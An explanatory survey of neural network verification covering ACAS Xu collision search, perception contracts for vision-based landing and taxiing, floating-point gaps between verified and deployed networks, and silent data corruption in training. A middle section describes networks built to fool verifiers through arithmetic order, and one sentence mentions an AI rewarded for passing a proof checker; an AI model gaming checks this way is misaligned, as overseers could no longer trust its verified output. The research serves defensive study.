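In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the closed-loop property that no encounter ends in a collision. Their assumptions favored the system: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range. The drone may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s.

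A forward analysis would have to follow every possible encounter, and most of them are harmless. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the state to a grid before it reaches a network, at first in steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. A network then has finitely many possible inputs, and running it on each one shows what it does.
2. Cover all collision states with grid cells. This takes 4 cells for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 for the last advisory and 2 for whether the aircraft fly level or approach each other vertically, or 1,267,200 in total.
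3. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. Under a fixed advisory, one second of flight is a linear transformation, so it has an exact inverse.
4. Run the networks on these earlier states, and keep only those where the output is the advisory that leads into the cell.
5. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, stop, because this is a valid start that leads to a collision. Otherwise repeat from step 3. If no states remain, the cell is safe.

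If an encounter ends in a collision, its last state lies in one of the cells, and every earlier state, back to the start, passes step 4. The rounded system therefore has no collisions if the search finds no valid start for any cell. The method doesn't depend on a network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size, provided they have few inputs.

Rounding can also create collisions that the original system doesn't have. Bak and Tran therefore took each starting state that led to a collision and simulated it again with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft didn't collide this time, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and searched again.

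### Collisions under ideal conditions

The first search usually found collisions in less than a minute, and they also happened in the original system. In one, a drone flying at 140 ft/s begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and collides just under a minute later. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might fix this.

In a second, more worrying case, a drone flies at 114 ft/s and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, on a heading 17 degrees away from the drone's. The network's first output, "clear of conflict", is correct, because the aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart if neither turned (calculated from the published starting position). When the intruder is about 54,500 ft away, the network outputs a weak right turn, which it repeats for most of the next minute. The drone turns back across the intruder's path, and 54 seconds after the first turn advisory the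 two aircraft are 254 ft apart.

A third case, with an intruder at only 390 ft/s, points to a defect in how the network's input encodes direction. The direction to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean "directly behind". A few seconds before the collision, this input jumps from one end to the other, although the aircraft have hardly moved, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.

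These cases are stronger evidence because they assume ideal conditions, so neither a noisy sensor nor a slow pilot can have caused the collisions. However, they involve an early prototype. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the ACAS Xu design developed by a standards group takes its advisories from lookup tables. The networks were a proposed alternative, so the collisions don't show a fault in any fielded system.

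### A proof for fast drones only

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried the proof again with the drone's speed restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. With a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, and found no path to a collision. For drones at 950 to 1,000 ft/s the proof failed again, and they found a real collision at 964 ft/s.

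The proof covers the closed loop, but only under narrow conditions. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 680 mph, faster than airliners normally cruise and far faster than most drones fly. The proof also applies to the system with rounded inputs, so it is useful only if the deployed system rounds them too. Bak and Tran think rounding could be attractive for certification, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, usually with a small loss in performance.

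The analysis also checks the distance only once a second. In the fastest head-on encounters, the aircraft cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could come too close between two checks. If a similar encounter started a fraction of a second earlier, a check would happen while the aircraft were inside the zone, so this gap is probably small, but the proof doesn't eliminate it. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

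Clavière and colleagues had already analysed the networks forwards and in continuous time. They fixed both speeds, assumed level flight and let the drone detect intruders only within 8,000 ft. Julian and Kochenderfer analysed HorizontalCAS, a simpler system inspired by ACAS Xu, also with fixed speeds. Their method can allow for pilot delay and sensor error, which the other two analyses leave out.

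| Analysis | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 200 | 185 | 227 processor-hours | Proved safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | 700 | 600 | About 12 days | Proved safe from 90.3% of starting states |
| Bak and Tran, restricted | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | 32 minutes | Rounded system proved safe |
| Bak and Tran, full range | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Usually under a minute | Collisions in the original system |

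Clavière and colleagues could not prove safety in 9.7% of cases, but these are not known collisions. Forward methods overestimate where the aircraft can go, so they may fail to prove that a safe case is safe. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a run-time monitor could switch to a more robust controller in the unproved states.

### What 1.5 million simulations miss

Engineers originally evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, which included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres. The simulations gave a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000, but couldn't show whether the noise or the networks caused the collisions.

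Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of the same size for each type of encounter, with random starting states and under their own ideal assumptions. In level flight, there were 17.07 collisions per batch on average, or about 1 in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft also approached each other vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch. At that rate, a team that runs a single batch has about a 93% chance of seeing no collisions.

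Random simulation also missed the more surprising collisions. In 150 million simulated level encounters, every collision had an intruder faster than 927 ft/s and a drone slower than 453 ft/s. The backward search found level collisions with an intruder at 390 ft/s and with a drone at 882 ft/s.

The simulations can still estimate how often collisions would occur, which the search can't. The search only finds collisions, and Bak and Tran's random starts don't reflect real traffic, in which one aircraft is rarely ten times as fast as the other. Engineers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of collisions with and without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, which a regulator may accept. But the regulator has to know about those collisions to make that decision, and in this case the usual evidence would probably not have revealed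 the collision from behind.

### How far closed-loop proofs reach in 2026

Closed-loop verification has become much faster, but the systems are still small. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER in *Closing the Loop*. The tool links the network and the equations of motion over all time steps into one large graph, so the methods that made open-loop verification fast work on the whole graph. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps.

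Four of the 12 problems have false requirements, which can't be proved. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. It took 79 seconds on a simple car model, compared with over an hour for an earlier tool of the same type and 13 seconds for a rival tool, CORA. None of the six tools compared solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 variables, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables isn't the only obstacle. The ACAS Xu collision with the slow intruder took 159 steps, about three times as many as the longest problem in this set, in a system that switches between networks.

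Working backwards is harder still for most systems. Bak and Tran could get an exact answer because ACAS Xu has only five advisories, each giving linear motion. For networks that control nonlinear systems, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly, so its methods approximate the answer. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines a long forward analysis with two to five backward steps. On the car model this was up to seven times faster than forward analysis alone, but it was slower on the easiest problem and gave mixed results on an aircraft model with six variables.

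Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoid much of this difficulty by using the original table as a complete specification for the network. They run the network on every grid point and store its mistakes in a small extra table, which the system checks first. In their best designs, the network is right on at least 97% of the points, and the combination reproduces the table exactly on all of them while fitting into current avionics memory. So far they have done this only for simplified horizontal and vertical systems, and the state spaces of the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table on the grid. Showing that the table's advisories keep the aircraft apart requires a separate closed-loop proof.

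## Automatic landing and taxiing: proved control with learned vision

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, so Bak and Tran could run them on every combination of rounded values. This is infeasible for a network that reads camera images. TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. It outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, which is the angle between its heading and that line.

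The rest of such a system is simple by comparison. In one version, the whole steering rule is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where φ is the steering angle, p the distance from the centre line and θ the heading error. With a model of how the aircraft rolls, people can prove that a rule like this keeps it on the taxiway if p and θ are right. They often aren't. On 11,108 images from Boeing, TaxiNet's estimates were off by an average of 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees, according to Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. The proof therefore needs a weaker assumption about the network, one that allows for errors.

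### Perception contracts

A perception contract is an assumption of this kind. For each true state x of the aircraft, such as its position and heading, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the camera and network may output. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) require two things of a contract. Let h(x, e) be the actual estimate in state x under conditions e, such as the lighting.

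- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimates from M(x), even the least helpful ones, the aircraft stays in the safe set R.
- Conformance: for every state x in a region X and all conditions e in a set E, h(x, e) lies in M(x).

Together, the two conditions make the real system safe. The proof is short if X contains all of R:

1. The aircraft starts in R.
2. As long as it is in R, it is also in X, so conformance applies and the next estimate lies in M(x).
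3. The correctness proof covers every estimate in M(x), so the next state is in R too.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for the rest of the run.

Correctness involves only the controller, the equations of motion and M(x), so standard tools can prove it. Conformance involves the camera, the network and the weather. Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, all networks conform, but the controller's input carries no information and nobody can prove the system safe. In the braking example, M(x) contained every distance within 10 m of the true one, so the car had to brake earlier.

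### Landing in simulated sunlight

Li and colleagues tried this on an automatic landing system. In their simulator, an aircraft approaches the runway from 2.3 km away at 10 m/s. A neural network finds key points of the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, or abandon the approach.

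The conditions were the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. Nobody knew in advance which combinations were safe, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to find out:

1. Sample states and lighting conditions, run the vision software on them, and fit M(x) so that it contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Calculate every state the aircraft could reach if its estimates came from M(x).
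3. If all of these states are inside the boxes, stop, because correctness holds.
4. If some are outside, divide the starting states into smaller groups, drop the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and start again.

If every reachable state at some moment is outside the boxes, the algorithm stops and returns the starting states and lighting as a counterexample. This happened for one set of starting positions, and all 30 simulated landings from the returned states failed.

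For another set, correctness held after 12 rounds. The algorithm had dropped much of the very dim and very bright light, as expected. It had also dropped a patch of nearly normal brightness that few engineers would have thought to exclude in advance. Glare from the sun hid the runway's key points there, although the software worked well with the sun at the same angle and dimmer ambient light.

Simulated landings support the result. All 30 in the remaining conditions stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 in the dropped conditions did not. But the proof needs strict conformance, meaning that M(x) contains every estimate, and M(x) contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. During the 30 safe landings it contained 29,590 of about 30,000, so an average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract. One landing left the region calculated to be reachable.

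The aircraft landed safely anyway because a contract requires more than is necessary, and a few bad estimates rarely matter. The evidence that these landings are safe therefore comes from the simulations rather than the proof, and 30 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence.

A second study, of a drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and poor light, had a similar outcome with an even weaker contract, in which M(x) contained 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 in other conditions were unsafe.

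### How many images conformance needs

Nobody can prove conformance for a real camera, so people estimate it from samples. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent samples, the true conformance rate is at most

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

below the measured rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. Strictly speaking, the inequality applies to a contract that someone fixed before drawing the samples. Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the same samples, so a careful tester would check it on a fresh set.

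A test with no violations gives a much tighter bound. If 1 frame in 1,000 violates the contract, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 independent frames is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 3,000 independent frames contain no violations, the violation rate is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence, as in the braking example.

In the simulations above, a landing took about 1,000 frames. The probability of at least one violation during a landing is at most the sum of the per-frame bounds, which is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Every probability is at most 1, so this guarantees nothing. Even if violations were independent, the bound would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

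To bound the risk at one in a thousand landings, the rate per frame has to be below one in a million. Showing this takes about three million clean frames, or about 1.5 trillion with Hoeffding's inequality. Three million frames is 3,000 landings' worth, and a team that had flown 3,000 independent landings without a failure could claim the same bound on failures without any contract. The contract helps when engineers change the controller, because they can redo the proof and keep the image data.

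The samples also have to be independent and come from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Frames from one approach share the same sun, runway and dirt on the lens, so a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand frames from different days. The bound applies only to the mix of images from which the sample was drawn, so any change in the weather or the runway voids it. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their drone's conformance varied with the mix, from 72.4% on the samples used for fitting to 93.6% on the simulated flights. The rate improved in this case, but nothing in the method ensures that.

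### Deriving the requirement from the controller

Researchers can also start from the controller and calculate what the network has to do. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet without using any images. It divides distance and heading into three ranges each, and at first allows any estimate in any state. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 m from the centre line or has turned more than 35 degrees away from it. A program works backwards from these failures and removes every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, meaning that the system is safe if the network satisfies it and unsafe otherwise.

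If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three estimates: "right of the line, pointing right", "right of the line, pointing straight" and "near the line, pointing right". Only the first is correct, but the network meets the requirement if it outputs any of the three. The requirement is therefore looser than ordinary accuracy, and engineers can test it on labelled images one at a time.

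Păsăreanu and colleagues still can't prove the assumption. They call a formal check of the camera and network infeasible, and suggest using the assumption as a run-time monitor instead. The true position isn't available during operation, so the monitor checks only the sequence of estimates. In effect, it tracks where the aircraft must be from the known starting point and the commands since then. The guarantee holds however bad the images are, but it depends on that starting point and on a very simple model of motion.

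The monitor would also interrupt the aircraft often. With TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability that it aborts the run approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. (Run-time assurance for taxiing belongs with the verified monitors discussed later.)

### Bright and dark taxiways

If a network sometimes violates its contract, one can still calculate how often the aircraft fails. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities in their closed-loop analysis. For example, 7,035 of the Boeing images show the aircraft pointing roughly straight ahead, and TaxiNet put 4,748 of them in the right range, so the model uses 0.675 as the probability of a correct reading in that case. A program then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. The calculation assumes that the images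 are representative and that their mix never changes.

Such a change is called distribution shift, and it greatly affects TaxiNet. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the images into bright and dark. TaxiNet's heading estimate was in the right range for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 time steps each, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts on the line and points straight ahead.

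| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

An engineer who didn't separate the images by condition would get the pooled figure, which is ten times too high for a bright day and not much more than half the true figure for the dark. More data with the same mix would not fix this. Separate tables fix it, but only for conditions that someone has thought of and collected images for. A wet taxiway or a new airport would need its own table.

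### Proving safety against generated images

Another approach keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a smaller taxiing network:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading.
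2. They trained a generator that takes a position, a heading and two extra numbers, and outputs a matching image. The extra numbers stand for everything else that varies, such as which part of a centre-line dash is in view.
3. They trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because verifiers could not handle the original.
4. They attached the generator to the taxiing network. The combination turns four numbers into a steering angle, with the image only an intermediate step.
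5. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering angles possible in each, and followed which cells the aircraft could reach.

The closed-loop proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. For some starting positions near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis couldn't rule out that it leaves the runway before reaching that region.

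The proof covers all images the generator can produce, so it applies to the real aircraft only if the generator can produce whatever the camera records. This conformance requirement is more demanding than a contract on two output numbers, because a whole image has to match. Katz and colleagues consider an exact match unlikely even for the training images, so they measure the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. Most distances are small, and the worst case they show is a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. But a network can react differently to a generated image and a similar camera image, and the proof covers only the generated image.

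The images were also easy ones, taken from 200 m of a single runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that the taxiing network works with only 8 by 16 grey pixels, whereas the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after noticing odd images near the ends. That is reasonable, but the numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which real conditions the narrower range leaves out.

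*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this last problem. In its generator, the extra numbers are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof over a range of numbers covers a stated range of conditions. The generator's images are also closer to the simulator's. For taxiing, they score 0.904 on a common similarity scale, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.849 for the generator that Katz and colleagues used in their proof.

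They ran the verification itself on a braking car, dividing its possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells:

| Generator | Similarity to simulator images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, greyscale | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New, colour | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

At full braking the car slows at about 7.9 m/s², so a collision is unavoidable from roughly 32% of the starting states (calculated from the published constants). The network and controller could have caused collisions in only a few of the remaining cells.

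The complete result, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, is for the generator with the poorer images. For colour images, the researchers replaced the original distance-estimating network with one that is easier to verify but has more than twice the average error. Both choices made the proof easier but made the verified system less like the one people would want to use. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera, and the camera is itself simulated. World models for general AI raise the same question of whether the model matches what it represents, on a far larger scale.

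### Correcting estimates during operation

The controller can also use a contract while the system is running, by inverting it. M(x) gives the estimates that are possible in a true state x, so the inverse contract gives the true states that are possible for an estimate, and the controller can prepare for the worst of them. If the network estimates 50 m and the true distance could be anything from 40 to 60 m, the car brakes as if the distance were 40 m.

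Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad in their laboratory. It was allowed to stop its motors only inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high around the pad's position. Conventional vision software looked for a printed marker, and only the inverse contract was learned. On test data, the true position was outside the predicted set less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely with the contract but not without it. This is the only one of these studies with a real flight, but the flight took place in a single room, and an accurate tracking system supplied the quadcopter's own position.

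Miao and colleagues (2026) used the same idea with learned vision. They collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states in 20 kinds of simulated weather and used them to train a network that outputs many possible true states for each estimate. The controller acts on the riskiest one. They proved that the car stays safe if the true state is always among those the network outputs. The method kept the car safe in 33 of 45 unsafe driving scenarios.

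The full test had 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception alone, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and all 45 failures occurred in fog or rain. The correction added an average of only 2.8% to the driving time in the scenarios it made safe. But on test data the set of possible states included the true state only 91.2% of the time, and the theorem requires 100%. Miao and colleagues expect the same problem with any contract learned from data.

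## Neural networks verified on paper and run on real chips

Even when the camera works perfectly, a network running in an aircraft can give a different output from the network in the proof. The ACAS Xu proofs treat each network as a formula over the real numbers. A computer evaluates that formula with numbers of limited precision, in an order that depends on the software and the chip, and both can change the output. Occasional circuit errors and changed bits in memory can also change it.

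### Sums that depend on precision and order

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a string of binary digits and a power of two that sets the size. Single precision keeps 24 significant digits and double precision keeps 53. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so in single precision the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision.

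The order of the steps matters too. In single precision,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Each neuron in a network computes a sum like this, often with hundreds of terms. A graphics processor splits the work among many circuits that run at the same time, so the order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On some systems the order also changes from run to run. The resulting differences in the sum are usually tiny, but a proof has to hold for every input, including those where a tiny difference changes the network's answer.

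*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors can lead to misclassifications that a verifier had ruled out, even in image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. Jia and Rinard looked for images that the verifier only just reported as safe, meaning that no small change to the image could alter its classification. Close to that limit, they found small changes that made the running network misclassify the image. The paper also notes that Reluplex, the program behind the ACAS Xu proofs, had already given occasional wrong answers on large benchmarks.

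### Sound for the formula, unsound for the chip

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that soundness can mean two things when a verifier analyses a neural network. Let f(x) be the output of the real-number network for input x. Let r(x, E) be the set of outputs that the same network can produce for x in a deployment environment E, which includes the number format, the chip, the libraries and every order of operations that may occur. Suppose we want to prove that the output is never negative for inputs in a region D.

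- Theoretical soundness: if the verifier reports success, then f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D.
- Practical soundness: if the verifier reports success, then z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E), for every x in D that the computer can represent.

Verifiers can satisfy the first definition without the second, and a simple sum is enough to show why. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each step. They round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the real-number result always lies between the two. Take this sum in single precision:

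1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴.

When the verifier adds the numbers from left to right, every intermediate result fits into 24 digits, so it never has to round. It correctly proves that the sum lies in the interval [2, 2]. But a chip that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the two 1s one at a time gets 2²⁴ after each addition because of rounding, so it ends with 0 instead of 2.

If the verifier also starts with 2²⁴, its interval is [0, 4], which contains both answers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed sum whenever the verifier uses the chip's order, precision and rounding. If the chip may use any order, however, a verifier that picks one order can miss a possible output. To be safe, it would have to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always produce these extremes, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem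 is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method stays fast as the sums get longer.

More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help. It gives a better answer about f, which is the wrong network.

### What the verifiers missed

Szász and colleagues tested existing verifiers on networks they had built to exploit this gap. They started with a classifier for handwritten digits and added a few neurons that react to the precision or the order of the arithmetic. A modified network classified 98.11% of the digits correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One of the networks switched between these two accuracies when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

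They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. A verifier passed if it reported that the modified network was not safe for any of the test images.

| What the network reacts to | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes in the third row to luck, since those verifiers use wider intervals or may happen to add in a different order. The hardest network never showed the fault in the eight environments they tested. The verifiers were still wrong to report it as safe, because an order of addition that triggers the fault is possible.

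Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce neurons like these. If a company trained the network itself, the risk is probably confined to inputs near the limit of what the verifier can prove, where Jia and Rinard searched. The risk is greater with a network from an untrusted source, because its designer may know which verifier the buyer uses. The buyer is then in much the same position as someone checking a Lean proof from an AI system that was rewarded for passing the checker.

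### Three ways to close the gap in arithmetic

One remedy is to avoid floating-point numbers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total doesn't get too large for the format. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which can replace floating-point numbers with integers, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a rounding error that can be bounded. The converted network uses coarser numbers, so it may be less accurate, and any proof has to be about this network rather than the original.

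Engineers can also keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of execution, so that the verifier can follow it exactly. This leaves less freedom to spread work across the chip, and graphics processors get much of their speed from that freedom. Engineers must also redo the proof whenever the library, chip or batch size changes.

The most thorough option is to verify the program that actually runs, including every rounding step. Jia and Rinard note that some solvers can do this in principle. In 2020, however, network verifiers used inexact arithmetic to save time, and nobody had applied the methods for analysing floating-point programs to the millions of operations in a network. A cruder approach is possible for small systems. Bak and Tran ran the ACAS Xu networks on every rounded input instead of reasoning about the networks, so their result should hold on an aircraft whose computer does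 the same arithmetic.

For networks that nobody has tampered with, an easier partial fix is for the verifier to require the output to clear zero by a margin. This would probably cover most rounding differences. Jia and Rinard rightly reject such ad hoc adjustments as a guarantee, because the margin rests on a guess at the largest rounding error, and the actual error could be larger.

### Wrong results without a warning

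All of these remedies rely on the chip doing its arithmetic correctly. Silent data corruption is a wrong hardware result that raises no error signal. A one-off bit flip from radiation can cause it, but in large data centres the cause is more often a manufacturing defect or an ageing circuit that fails only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. Error-correcting memory can't catch a calculation error, because the number is already wrong when it reaches the memory.

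Such errors are rare on any one chip. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to them in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model. With about 16,000 graphics processors, that is one interruption in roughly 400 processor-years, or one every nine days for the whole training run, counting only errors that somebody noticed. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

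An error during training doesn't invalidate a later proof about the network, because the verifier analyses whatever weights training produced. But nobody can verify a large language model this way, so people rely on tests and the training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. Both can miss damage caused by a training error.

### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they computed wrong results. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at once. A compiler fixed the order of operations, and all the healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from a hardware fault. (This also shows that a fixed order is practical on real accelerators, at least within one machine.)

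On the worst of the faulty machines, almost 3% of the numbers in one type of calculation were wrong, while three others made no errors in the same test. Errors often came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than a hundred. Even so, the effect on the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, was small: the error was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

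During pre-training, the loss was practically the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. On most machines they drifted at a similar rate, however often errors occurred. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that training itself then moves the weights further from the original path. The new path usually seems about as good as the old one.

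The researchers also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on six question-answering tasks. On most machines, accuracy was close to normal, and the answers changed no more than when the researchers shuffled the training data differently. In one run, the training loss jumped near the end, and the model got none of the test questions right on a task where the healthy machine's model scored 90.79%. Jumps on other machines came earlier, and training recovered from them.

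One machine made very few errors when the researchers compared each intermediate result, but made errors at every step when they compared only once per step. The extra comparisons keep the chip less busy, and this defect seems to appear under heavy load, so a test that slows the machine down can hide it.

### Which errors fade

Nobody can control when a faulty machine fails, so other researchers insert the errors themselves. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training small language models on one graphics processor. For one of the more damaging types of fault, they varied how often it occurred during 1,000 steps of training:

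| Steps with a fault | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| All | 7.38 |

Training tolerates occasional errors because later correct steps make up for them. Only bit flips in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its size, measurably changed the loss. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, mostly faded. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did more harm because they feed directly into the weights.

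Faults also caused gradient clipping, a common safeguard, to discard entire gradients. Clipping shrinks any gradient whose size exceeds a threshold τ by multiplying it by τ divided by its size. If a fault makes the size infinite, the factor is τ/∞ = 0, and the step contributes no new gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the same in a run on thousands of processors, where one faulty chip could waste a step for all of them.

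Persistent defects are more worrying than single flips. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 processor and recorded the error patterns that got past its safeguards. They applied these patterns to one of sixteen processors in 7,664 complete training runs of two GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended within 1% of normal quality, measured by how well the model predicts text. Defects that acted in at most 1% of training steps had no distinguishable effect on this measure.

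How the other runs failed depended on the number format. These are the results for the smaller model (the second column is calculated from the other two):

| Format | Normal quality | Finished with changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The 8-bit format crashes most often, but it arguably fails in the better way, because a crash wastes time but is obvious, while a run that finishes with a damaged model may go unnoticed. Some of the larger models scored close to normal on text prediction but worse on two language tests, so the text prediction measure didn't reveal all the damage.

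An error that barely changes the loss can still do lasting damage to a model during training. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of each part of a model in turn. Most errors in the forward pass made the loss jump and then faded. But errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model takes into account, caused only a small jump and left the most damage at the end. Later calculations dampen these errors, so the loss rises only slightly, but the model has still attended to the wrong words and training adjusts the weights accordingly.

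Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass more robust than this. The difference may come from the size of the faults, since Altenbernd's team flipped one bit position in a small part of the chip, whereas Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time and flipped four bits in each. Both teams used error rates far above those in real data centres, so their results are good evidence of what kinds of damage can occur but not of how often it does.

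### The price of noticing

Ma and colleagues tried checksums, which add redundant rows and columns to a matrix multiplication so that a mistake shows up as a mismatch. The checksums didn't detect errors reliably on their machines. They suggest instead having one spare group of machines repeat the work of a different group at each step. If a run uses 100 groups, this adds about 1% to the hardware. The spare group would catch a one-off error only 1% of the time, but if it checked the groups in turn, it would catch a defect that acts at every step within about 100 steps.

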